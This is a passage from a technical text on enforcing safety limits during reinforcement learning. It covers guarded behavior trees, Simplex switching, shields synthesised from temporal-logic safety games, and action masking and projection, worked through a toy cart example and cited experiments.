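This backup controller performs the task, whereas the backup controllers used to compute implicit sets only keep the machine safe. While time remains, the second Fallback succeeds and the tick reaches the learner. Once the time limit has passed, the backup controls the machine until it reaches the goal. The learner can therefore delay completion by at most that limit. When the backup returns Success, the tick moves on to the learner, so both must have the same success region. Otherwise the learner could take control again after the backup had completed the task.

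The guard and the backup controller can still work against each other. If the guard returns control in a state from which the backup cannot reach the goal, the task fails. If the guard takes over on the backup's route to the goal, it may push the machine back repeatedly. Sprague and Ögren's first theorem excludes both problems by requiring the guard's success region to consist of exactly the goal and B, the set of states from which the backup reaches the goal. They acknowledge that an exact match is sometimes hard to achieve or verify.

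Their second theorem replaces the match with hysteresis. The guard has a small success region S′ and a large one S″, with

S′ ⊂ B ⊂ S″.

The guard takes over only when the machine leaves S″ and keeps control until the machine is inside S′. From there, the backup can reach the goal without leaving S″, so the guard does not interrupt it. In states inside S″ but outside B, the backup might circle forever without triggering the guard. The theorem therefore assumes that the machine leaves S″ in finite time from these states, after which the guard brings it into S′.

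Sprague and Ögren tested the design on the inverted pendulum from the previous section, a pole mounted on a cart. The controller has to swing the pole up from hanging and balance it with the cart at the centre of the track. The guard drives the cart back to the centre before it returns control, so S′ is a small region around the centre and S″ is the whole strip within d_safe of the centre. In Lemma 3, which applies the theorem to the pendulum, the two definitions are swapped, but the pseudocode has them right.

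The learner was a neural network with three hidden layers of 50 nodes. Sprague and Ögren computed optimal trajectories and trained the network to reproduce the commands in 354,918 state-command pairs, instead of using reinforcement learning. They measured the time to reach the goal and the impulse, which is the total force applied over time.

| Controller | Time to converge (s) | Impulse (N·s) |
|---|---|---|
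| Optimal trajectory | 10.249 | 3.696 |
| Neural network alone | 10.253 | 3.734 |
| Model-based controller alone | 20.161 | 8.402 |
| Combined tree | 14.785 | 4.479 |

The combined tree took 44 percent longer than the network alone and used 20 percent more impulse. Compared with the model-based controller, which served as the backup, it was 27 percent faster and used 47 percent less impulse. A tight time limit could explain much of the delay. In one simulation, the backup takes over after 10 seconds, so it would replace a network that needs 10.253 seconds just before the network finished.

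These figures measure how much the guarantee hinders a learner that is already close to optimal, but not how much the tree helps a poor one, which is when an engineer would want it.

The simulated guard also left the backup less room than the proof assumes. The proof sets d_safe to π²(π + ū), where ū is the largest command, because the model-based controller never goes farther than that from the centre. This distance is more than 31 units for any ū, but in the simulation that demonstrates the emergency controller, that controller takes over at a distance of 4. With so little room, the proof no longer rules out the guard interrupting the backup on its way to the goal.

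### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers had a similar design before roboticists adopted behavior trees. The Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues combines an advanced controller, which performs well but is unverified, with a verified baseline controller. A decision module switches to the baseline when necessary. In a guarded tree, the learner corresponds to the advanced controller, the recovery action to the baseline, and the safety condition with its reactive Sequence to the decision module.

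The decision module can check the command as well as the state. Phan and colleagues describe a module that switches if the proposed command would, within one step, take the system to a state from which the baseline cannot guarantee safety. At (5, 2), where the guard always brakes, this module would brake only if the learner chose to accelerate.

Phan and colleagues also list a version that checks only the state. It shrinks the baseline's safe region by the farthest distance the system can move in one step, the same idea as the margin in Lemma 2. To use the later, more permissive switch in a behavior tree, an engineer has to run the learner, check its command and only then send the command to the motors.

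In the original Simplex design, the baseline keeps control until a person re-enables the advanced controller. If the cart's learner chose to accelerate at (5, 2), the baseline would brake to (6, 1) and then to (6, 0), where the cart would stop short of cell 8. The guarded tree returns control to the learner at (6, 1).

Permanent switching makes sense when the advanced controller is new software that has just shown a fault. It suits a learner less well, since a learner that gives one bad command near an obstacle may still drive well in open space. Phan and colleagues therefore extended Simplex to return control to the learner automatically, as Desai and colleagues had done in SOTER. Phan and colleagues consider SOTER's test for returning control more conservative than simulating the learner's actual behavior, because the test has to allow for every command the learner could give.

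### Ordering several guards

A machine with several limits needs several guards, and their order determines which limit takes precedence. In Sequence(guard A, guard B, learner), everything to the right of guard A, including guard B's recovery, counts as the learner in Lemma 2. Guard A's margin must therefore exceed the largest step that either the learner or guard B's recovery can take. If it does, guard A's limit holds however badly guard B works.

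Guard B has no such protection, because the tick does not reach it while guard A is recovering. Guard A's recovery may therefore carry the machine into a state that guard B should prevent. For this reason, the limit whose violation has the worst consequences should come first. To keep both limits, the engineer also has to show that guard A's recovery stays out of guard B's obstacle region.

Ordering the guards cannot resolve every conflict between them. Suppose a drone has to stay above 1000 feet and return to a charger on the ground when its battery falls to 20 percent. If the altitude guard comes first, the battery guard makes the drone descend to 1000 feet, the altitude guard makes it climb, and the two alternate until the battery is empty. If the battery guard comes first, the drone lands but breaks the altitude limit on the way down. The engineer has to change a condition, for example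 by allowing the drone to fly below 1000 feet when it is over its landing pad.

Some systems change priorities while the machine is running. *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution* (Pezzato, Hernández Corbato and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier planner that resolves conflicts by moving subtrees to a different priority. Colledanchise and Ögren discuss a Fallback that ranks its children by expected usefulness. In their example, a burglar escapes if there is a getaway car and fights if he has the better weapon. Such a Fallback suits a choice between two recoveries inside one guard. If the guards themselves can change order, the engineer has to check the margins and recoveries for every order that may occur.

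## Building a shield from a model of the environment

The guard has to brake at (5, 2). To block only acceleration there, a safety layer needs a list of the safe actions for each state. In a procedure by Alshiekh and colleagues, an engineer writes a formal statement of the limit and a rough model of the environment, and software computes the list from them.

### Writing the limit as a formula

The statement uses linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The cart's limit is G(p ≤ 9), a single condition on the state that must always hold.

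The running example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank with a more complicated limit. The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the specification is

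G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

If a valve is open now and closed at the next step, the second line requires it to stay closed for two more steps. The third line is the same rule for opening.

The procedure works for safety specifications, in which every violation can be detected after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. Könighofer and colleagues contrast this with the requirement that a drone eventually reach its destination, which no finite flight can violate because the drone might still arrive. A shield can help with such a goal only indirectly, for instance by keeping the drone from draining its battery.

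### The safety automaton and its memory

Software translates the formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that changes state according to what happens at each step. If the run breaks the specification, the automaton enters an error state. The cart's automaton needs only one state besides the error state. The valve's automaton must track the current setting and whether it has lasted one, two, or at least three seconds, which makes six combinations. It enters the error state if the valve closes one second after opening, but not if it closes after three seconds.

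A guard that reads only the water level and the valve's current setting can't enforce this rule. If the valve is open and the tank holds 50 litres, whether the learner may close the valve depends on when the valve opened. The guard would need a counter that restarts whenever the setting changes and advances on every tick, including ticks when the learner is in control. With this counter, and a recovery action that picks the safe setting whenever only one is safe, the guard would restrict the learner no more than a shield does. This is because the tank has only two actions, so ruling out one leaves only the other.

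### The abstraction

The safety automaton describes what must not happen. A second automaton, the abstraction, specifies which observations may follow each action. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. The tank's abstraction tracks the water level but not the heater's energy use, which the learner has to discover for itself. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the destination.

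The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it includes every sequence of observations the real environment can produce. It may also include sequences that never occur, which make the shield stricter than necessary but not unsafe. Omitting a possible sequence is dangerous, because if 3 litres per second can flow into the real tank and the abstraction allows for only 2, the shield may let the tank overflow.

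### Solving the game

The next step combines the two automata into a game between the environment and the system that controls the valve. Each game state pairs a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction. In each round, the environment picks an observation, and then the system picks an action. The system loses if the safety automaton enters its error state and the environment has so far behaved as the abstraction allows.

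The tank's game has 602 states. One state merges all errors, and another merges all cases in which the environment has departed from the abstraction. The other 600 match six valve states times a hundred water levels.

The backward computation used for the cart also finds the winning region of a game, with one change. An action now counts as safe only if every possible response e of the environment leads back into the set:

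Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : for some action a, f(s, a, e) ∈ Wₖ for every e}

The cart has had no opponent so far, so its winning region is the same 36 states as before. On a slippery track, where the cart may slide one extra cell whenever it moves, the region shrinks to 33 states. It loses (8, 2) because a cart that brakes there may slide to cell 10, and it loses (5, 3) and (6, 3) as a result. The shield must now also forbid coasting at (5, 2), since that may take the cart to (8, 2).

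For the tank, the solution includes two thresholds that are not in the formula. The shield doesn't let the learner open the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. When the level is too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

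If the start state lies outside the winning region, no shield can guarantee the specification, so the engineer has to relax the specification or improve the machine.

If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the system wins the game automatically, because it only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. A shield built from this game allows every action from then on. A deployed shield therefore needs a separate check for such mismatches and a fallback for when one occurs. For a machine that has left the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available.

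### Reading off the allowed actions

Let W be the winning region and δ(g, l, a) the game state that follows state g when the environment shows observation l and the system takes action a. A preemptive shield gives the learner the list

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

This list is never empty as long as the environment behaves in ways the abstraction allows, because every state in the winning region has at least one safe action. A post-posed shield applies the same test to the learner's action and replaces it with one from the list if it fails.

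Alshiekh and colleagues allow this replacement to be arbitrary as long as it is fixed. Any choice is safe, but some choices waste time. Take the learner that always accelerates from (6, 0). If the shield replaces unsafe acceleration with braking, the cart stops and starts as it did under the guard and lands on cell 8 at the third step. If the shield replaces it with coasting where coasting is safe, the run is

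(6, 0), (7, 1), (8, 1), (9, 1), (9, 0),

and the cart lands on cell 8 at the second step. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, follow this principle and pick the safe command closest to the learner's. They point out that it doesn't guarantee good performance in the long run, and they consider the best choice of replacement an open problem. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one.

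### Minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation of the limit. If the shield blocks an action, then after that action the environment could force a violation in finitely many steps, using only moves that the abstraction permits. An environment that makes each of these moves with positive probability is consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, and in it the action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. The real environment could be this one, so the shield has to block the action.

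The interference is therefore minimal only for the given abstraction. If the engineer builds the cart's shield for a slippery track and the track is dry, the shield still blocks coasting at (5, 2), even though coasting there would be safe.

### The cart under a shield and under a guard

On the dry track, the winning region has 36 states with three actions each, or 108 state-action pairs. The shield allows a pair if the next state (p′, v′) satisfies p′ + v′(v′ − 1)/2 ≤ 9. The guard allows all three actions in the 24 states where the learner may drive and none in the other 12.

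| Speed v | State-action pairs | Allowed by the shield | Left to the learner by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 29 | 27 |
| 1 | 30 | 26 | 21 |
| 2 | 27 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 108 | 90 | 72 |

The guard restricts the cart less than the difference of 18 pairs suggests. Twelve of the pairs are braking in states where the guard itself brakes, so the cart can make those moves under either layer. The other six are coasting, which is a real extra option in all of their states except (9, 0). The two layers therefore differ in five states: (7, 1), (8, 1), (4, 2), (5, 2) and (6, 2).

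Those five states can still slow the cart down. From (4, 1), a shielded learner can accelerate to (6, 2) and coast to (8, 2), landing on cell 8 in two steps. If the learner accelerates under the guard, the guard brakes at (6, 2) and again at (7, 1), and the cart needs four steps. The learner's fastest option under the guard is to coast to (5, 1) first and land on cell 8 at the third step.

Both safety layers leave the four-step safe run from the start cell unchanged, so an engineer who compared only the fastest times from that cell would find no difference between the layers.

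### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee holds from the first step of training, even if the learner acts at random, because the proof does not depend on how the learner chooses its actions. It does require that the run starts in the winning region, that the abstraction covers everything the real environment does, and that the shield receives correct observations. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a vision system misclassifying an object, an error that a shield cannot prevent.

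The shield also has to stay in place after training, because a learner that has never had an accident has had no reason to learn how to avoid one. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake in which a player loses by crashing into the other snake or into itself. They trained neural networks with and without a shield that blocked moves with too high a risk of a collision in the near future, and then had each network play 1,000 games.

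| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | 870 | 913 |
| Behind a shield | 698 | 906 |
| Behind a shield, with a penalty for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |

The three networks played about equally well with the shield on, but with it off, the two that had trained with a shield did clearly worse than the one that had not. The penalties recovered less than half of the lost performance.

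### Conditions for convergence

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues show that, under two conditions, these algorithms still converge when a shield is added. They treat the environment and the shield together as a new Markov decision process, in which the learner converges to the best policy that the shield permits.

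The learner must observe the state of the shield as well as the state of the environment. In the tank example, a post-posed shield overrides the learner's command to close the valve unless the valve has been open for three seconds. A learner that observed only the level and the valve's setting would find that the same action had different results in what looked like the same state. The learner in the cart example needs no extra information, because the cart's position and speed already determine which actions the shield allows.

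A post-posed shield must also choose replacement actions by a fixed rule. The choice may be random and may depend on the state and the learner's ranking of actions, but the probabilities for a given state and ranking must not change over time. If an engineer changed the cart's replacement action from braking to coasting halfway through training, the learner would face a different environment from then on.

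Under these conditions, an algorithm's existing proof of convergence still holds when a shield is added. If a neural network is trained with an algorithm that has no such proof, adding the shield does not provide one.

### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in 2017 on five small tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Safety limit | Time to compute the shield |
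|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s |
| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | Not reported |
| Water tank | The level and valve rules above | Under 1 s |

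On the grids, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards. On the 9×9 grid, a shielded robot reached the highest reward, but an unshielded one with a large penalty for unsafe actions never did. On the 15×9 grid, only a robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrected ones found the shortest route.

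The car shows how coarse an abstraction can be. The learner, a neural network, received the car's exact position and heading in a square of 480 by 480 pixels, while the shield received only the sides on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. That was enough because the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by 7.5 degrees per step, so it could drive in a circle with a radius of about 23 pixels. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

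In Seaquest, the learner received only the screen image, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations and left the learner's performance unchanged. On the water tank, both the shielded and unshielded learners found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

These results support the claim that a shield doesn't have to slow learning, but the tasks suited the method. The abstractions matched both grids exactly, and the Seaquest simulator provided perfect observations. Alshiekh and colleagues also present the comparisons as learning curves, without statistics over repeated runs.

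### How the state space limits synthesis

Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of its graph. They add that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. The earlier machine, with six variables and a trillion states, is too large for these methods unless the engineer finds a smaller abstraction.

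An engineer can handle continuous variables, such as a robot's position, by dividing the range of each variable into cells and treating each cell as one state. Corsi and colleagues did this for a simulated wheeled robot with two position variables and a heading. Their tool stores sets of cells as binary decision diagrams, which are compact logical formulas, instead of listing every cell. With the coarsest of three grids, building the abstraction and computing the shields took 3 minutes 12 seconds on a personal computer. The finest grid had about four times as many cells and took 19 minutes.

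The grid makes the shield stricter, because an action counts as safe only if it is safe from every point in the cell. The shield can therefore reject safe actions, or find no safe action where one exists. Smaller cells reduce this problem but increase the computing time.

The robot discovered obstacles only as it approached them, so the specification changed as it moved. Corsi and colleagues could not compute a shield in advance for every arrangement of obstacles, because even the coarsest grid divided the visible area into 400 squares, which allows 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements. Instead, they computed one shield per square in advance, each for an obstacle in that square alone, and combined the relevant ones while the robot was driving.

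Combining shields means keeping only the actions that all of them allow, but this can leave a state with no actions. Suppose the cart must also never land on cell 7. At (5, 3), the original shield allows only braking, which leads to (7, 2), and a shield for the new limit forbids that. The combined shield has to delete (5, 3), then every action that leads to it, and so on, as in the backward computation. This clean-up starts from a much smaller set of actions than synthesis from scratch would. In 70 random navigation problems for each grid, it took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. The robot never hit an obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck.

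*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model of a partially observable environment into submodels so that the computation can run in parallel.

### Computing the shield while the machine runs

Most machines visit only a small fraction of their possible states, so a shield can postpone its computation until the machine approaches a decision. In the Snake game, the shield analyses the next crossing while the snake is still in the corridor. It builds a small model of everything both snakes could do up to a fixed number of steps beyond that crossing, and calculates the risk of each turn.

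Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 of these computations. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the worst case, and looking 20 steps ahead took up to about 3 seconds. For comparison, they cite an earlier shield for a similar game, which looked 10 steps ahead and took about 6 hours to compute in advance. The settings differed, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the time saved.

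The computation time still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the method sets no upper bound on it. If the snake reaches the crossing before the computation finishes, it has to wait, which a robot in a factory corridor can do but an aircraft cannot.

A limited look-ahead also weakens the guarantee, because a machine can enter a state where a violation is unavoidable but happens after the last step examined. On the cart's track, looking three steps ahead is enough to block the same actions as the full shield, because a cart outside the winning region can delay its fall by at most one step. For a larger machine, an engineer who doesn't know the winning region doesn't know the longest possible delay either, and has to choose the look-ahead from experience.

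A shield computed in advance can also be slow to use. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, synthesised a shield for a simulated particle that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Because its inputs were continuous, the shield had to solve a logical problem at every step instead of looking up the answer in a table. Synthesis took 2.69 seconds, but calling the shield at each step multiplied the computing time of an episode by 31 to 40. Yet the shield changed at most 11 percent of the actions of any of the five networks tested.

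Corsi and colleagues used a verification program to find the input regions where a trained network always acts safely, and switched the shield off there. The shield then ran on 29 to 45 percent of steps, and the computing time was 13 to 22 times that of the network alone. Verifying each network took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a computing cluster. Each result applies to one trained network, so an engineer who retrains the network has to verify it again but can keep the same shield.

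## Masking, replacing and projecting actions

A list of allowed actions keeps the cart on the track only if every action the cart takes has to come from that list. Krasowski and colleagues classify the ways of enforcing this by how they change the action. Masking removes forbidden actions before the learner chooses one. Replacement substitutes another action if the learner chooses an unsafe one. Projection substitutes the allowed action closest to the unsafe one.

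### The formulas

In the masking formula from the introduction, φ(s, a) is 1 for every action verified as safe. These actions form the set A_φ(s), which may omit some safe actions but must never contain an unsafe one. Replacement executes

a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise,

where ψ(s) is either a random draw from A_φ(s) or the command of a failsafe controller. Projection executes

arg min dist(a, â) over all â with φ(s, â) = 1,

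where dist measures how far apart two actions are.

With the learner's earlier probabilities at (5, 2), the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement, random | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacement, always braking | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Only the mask preserves the learner's 3:2 preference for coasting over braking. Under the other methods, the executed actions follow a different distribution from the one the policy computed. Krasowski and colleagues warn that this may cause problems for on-policy algorithms, which assume that their training data come from the current policy.

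The methods also need different information. Masking requires checking whether each action is safe in the current state, while replacing unsafe actions with those of a failsafe controller requires checking only the action the learner chose. Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for two braking forces but not for "buy an item" and "attack".

The closest safe action isn't always a good one. At (5, 2), projection replaces acceleration with coasting, which takes the cart to (7, 2), where only braking is safe. Braking would have taken it to (6, 1), where all three actions are safe. Krasowski and colleagues also found in experiments that projecting onto the edge of the allowed set often left a much smaller set for the next step.

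For continuous commands, engineers often write the constraint with a control barrier function, a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. (Krasowski and colleagues print this without the minus sign, which would force the machine to keep moving away from the edge.) Take a vehicle that sets its speed directly, with h as its distance from a drop in metres and α(h) = 0.5h. Four metres from the drop it may approach at up to 2 m/s, so projection reduces a command of 3 m/s to 2 m/s. One metre away, the limit is 0.5 m/s. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, a solver can find the projection efficiently, but finding a suitable h is difficult, especially among moving obstacles.

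Model predictive control is the other common formulation. The solver searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the machine safe and brings it into a backup set, with the first command as close as possible to the learner's. If there is no such sequence, the machine continues with the last one the solver found. Krasowski and colleagues needed such a fallback in practice because small numerical errors made some projections unsolvable.

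### Why the masked gradient is valid

A policy network for discrete actions outputs a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual way to implement a mask, which is to replace the logits of forbidden actions with a large negative number such as −10⁸. Softmax then gives those actions practically zero probability and rescales the other probabilities.

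A policy gradient algorithm changes the network's parameters θ in the direction G ∇ log π(a|s), where G is the return that followed action a. The derivative of log π(a|s) is 1 minus the action's probability for the chosen action's logit, and minus the probability of the respective action for every other logit. If the cart brakes at (5, 2) and G = 1, the logits receive these updates:

| Logit | Unmasked probabilities | Masked probabilities |
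|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | −0.5 | 0 |
| Coast | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Brake | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the second column is still a proper gradient, even though the mask comes from outside the network. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of θ and the standard policy gradient theorem applies to it. The proof covers only the masked policy, and this training does not optimise what the network would do without the mask.

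*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out a side effect of the zero in the table. Training lowers the probability of an allowed action that turns out badly, but it does not correct a forbidden one.

### Masks in Q-learning

A Q-learning algorithm estimates the return Q(s, a) of each action and needs the mask in more than one place. The learner must explore only among allowed actions and pick the best of those when it exploits. The mask must also enter the target towards which the algorithm moves its estimate, which Krasowski and colleagues give as

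r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over a′ in A_φ(s′).

Suppose the cart coasts from (3, 2) to (5, 2). With the earlier reward of 10 for landing on cell 8 and γ = 0.9, coasting and braking at (5, 2) are each worth 9. If the network estimates 10 for accelerating there, taking the maximum over all actions, including masked ones, gives a target of 9 for the step from (3, 2) instead of the correct 8.1. The masked learner never accelerates at (5, 2), so no experience there would correct the estimate.

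### Masks against penalties

Huang and Ontañón compared masking invalid actions with penalizing them in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The task was to have a worker harvest resources and carry them to a base. Each action consisted of eight numbers, the first of which selected a unit by its location on the map. Usually only two locations held a unit that the agent could command, so larger maps had more invalid choices. The mask covered only the choice of unit and the choice of attack target. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action, trained each agent for 500,000 steps and averaged the results over four random seeds.

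| Map | Chance of a valid unit at random | Return, best penalty | Return, mask | Return, mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 40.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 2.0% | 0.50 | 40.00 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 1.00 | 40.00 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 0.3% | 0.50 | 40.00 | 17.37 |

The masked agents found their first reward within the first 0.08 percent of training on every map. On the smallest map, agents given the largest penalty learned to avoid invalid actions altogether but harvested nothing.

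Huang and Ontañón also tested a programming mistake that is easy to make, in which the agent samples from the masked probabilities but updates its policy with the unmasked ones. These agents still learned the task, but their policies changed far more between updates. On the largest map, they took 49 percent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 percent for the correct version.

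An invalid action in this game only wastes a turn, so the experiment is evidence about learning speed, not safety. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the failure of unmasked training. When an action is invalid in the states the learner visits early, training lowers its probability there. The network shares parameters between states, so the probability also falls in states the learner has not yet reached, including those where it needs the action. For a network with fixed features and n actions, they prove that this probability is at most e^(−K)/n, where K grows with each update.

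In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability that an unmasked agent would descend a staircase while standing on one fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. A mask prevents this because forbidden actions receive no gradient. The unmasked agents eventually recovered, but the best of them ended with a return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the same network with a mask.

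### Removing the mask

Huang and Ontañón thought their agents still behaved usefully without the mask, and on the larger maps the returns in the table are much higher than those of penalised agents. But on the 24×24 map, an agent without its mask selected an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. If the mask were enforcing a safety limit, any one of those choices could be a violation.

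Newer results from removing the masks are worse. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed them, the Craftax return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. In a simpler game, where the agent had to open doors along a corridor, the return fell from about 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. They then trained the network to predict which actions were valid and used its predictions as the mask, which brought the Craftax return to 43.2. The predictions were 99 percent accurate, which is enough for a game. But a predicted mask does not provide the guarantee of a verified one, because a wrong prediction can allow a fatal action.

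### Empty masks

A mask that forbids only actions leading directly to a fall has the same flaw as the earlier check, which looked only at the next state. At (6, 3), it allows acceleration because the cart lands on (9, 3), which is still on the track. At (9, 3), braking takes the cart to cell 11 and the other two actions take it to cell 12. All three actions cause a fall, so the mask forbids them all and the masking formula divides zero by zero.

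Software may hide this. If the program sets all three logits to −10⁸, softmax gives each action a probability of one third. The cart then picks a fatal action at random, and the program reports no error. Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, has a function that draws random actions under a mask. According to the Farama Foundation's *Fundamental Spaces*, this function returns the first action in the space if the mask allows none.

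No action at (9, 3) can save the cart, so the intervention has to come earlier. Krasowski and colleagues approve an action only if the next state is safe and has an approved action of its own. For the cart, this rule gives the control-invariant set again and allows only braking at (6, 3).

Even a mask built this way can become empty if the model is wrong, a sensor fails or the engineer combines several masks. The program should check for an empty mask before it samples, and hand control to a recovery action if it finds one. An engineer could instead leave braking permanently unmasked, which keeps the program running but doesn't make braking safe. In either case, the program should log the event separately from ordinary interventions, because it means an assumption behind the mask has failed. In simulation, the engineer can end the run and find the earlier action that the mask should have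 blocked. For a model as small as the cart's, a program can check every reachable state for an empty mask before training starts.

### Continuous actions

When the action is a real number, such as a motor force, the learner samples from a probability density, so the sum in the masking formula becomes an integral of the density over the allowed set. This integral is easy to compute in one dimension. For example, if the cart's learner draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with mean 0 and only negative values are safe, the mask removes half of the distribution and doubles the density of the rest. With several motors and an irregular allowed set, the integral generally has no closed-form solution.

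Krasowski and colleagues avoided the integral by rescaling the whole range of actions linearly onto a smaller box:

ã = (a − min A) (max A_φ − min A_φ) / (max A − min A) + min A_φ

If actions range from −1 to 1 and the safe ones from −0.5 to 0.5, a command of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and a command of 0.4, which was already safe, becomes 0.2. The method also requires the allowed set to be a box with the same centre as the full range, which suits some machines poorly. The lift of a drone with two rotors depends on the sum of their thrusts and its rotation on the difference, so the safe range for one rotor depends on the other. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Excluding the Irrelevant* that they often could not find a suitable box for such a drone.

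They developed masks for other convex sets, meaning sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points.

| Mask | How it produces an allowed action | Computing time relative to no mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ray mask | Moves the action along a line towards the centre of the allowed set | 2.7 |
| Generator mask | Lets the network choose coordinates in a box, then maps them linearly onto the allowed set | 1.6 |
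| Distributional mask | Cuts off the density outside the allowed set and samples from the rest by a random walk | about 170 |

The times are for a simulated walking robot with six motors and a limit on their combined power. The ray mask scales the action's offset from the centre c:

aʳ = c + (λ_r / λ)(a − c),

where λ_r and λ are the distances from c to the edges of the allowed set and of the full action space in the direction of a. This mapping doesn't depend on θ, so the usual policy gradient needs no correction. The generator mask requires an allowed set with the shape of a zonotope, the image of a box under a linear map.

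On the walking robot, the ray mask reached an average return of 1,942, while random replacement reached 235. Ordinary training, with no power limit enforced, did slightly better than the ray mask but exceeded the limit on almost every step. All three masks beat replacement in a task where a point had to steer around an obstacle, but replacement did about as well as the masks on two drone tasks.

The distributional mask is the closest equivalent of the discrete one, but its sampling was slow and its gradient treated the integral as a constant. Such a gradient may point in the wrong direction, because it ignores how a change in the policy shifts probability into or out of the allowed set. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) show that learners using the original, untruncated density for their updates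 struggled or failed to learn on obstacle tasks in two and three dimensions.

They therefore approximate the integral with one over a box that fits inside or around the allowed set, which has a formula when the policy's action dimensions are independent. The box affects only the learning update, and the executed action still comes from the exact allowed set, so a poor estimate can slow learning without making the machine unsafe. The box around the set gave the least accurate integrals in most of their numerical tests but often the best returns, perhaps because very small integrals made the calculation unstable. In one drone experiment, the uncut density did slightly better than any of the estimates.

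To sample faster, they draw from the original density up to a fixed number of times (100 in their timing tests) and start the random walk only if none of the draws is allowed. If the allowed set consists of separate convex pieces, the algorithm picks a piece according to its probability and then samples within it. The random walk does not work on other non-convex sets. For those, they recommend using a known safe action if none of the draws is allowed, although this biases the samples.

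Projection avoids the integral, but its gradient can be zero. If the highest safe acceleration is 0, proposals of 0.3 and 0.9 both become 0. A small change to either proposal leaves the executed action the same, so an algorithm that differentiates through the projection gets no information about which way to adjust the policy.

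## Enforcing safety when the dynamics are random or unknown

The guards, shields and masks so far depend on each state having an action that is certain to be safe. Suppose the cart's brakes ignore a command 5 percent of the time, independently at each step, and the cart then coasts. No moving cart is certain to stop, because the brakes could fail at every step. If the environment in the safety game chooses when they fail, the winning region shrinks from 36 states to the ten in which the cart stands still, and the shield never lets the learner leave cell 0. But a cart at (1, 1) that keeps braking falls only if the brakes fail nine times in a row, which has a probability of about two in a trillion. An engineer who wants the cart to move has to accept some risk and decide how much.

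### A cart with unreliable brakes

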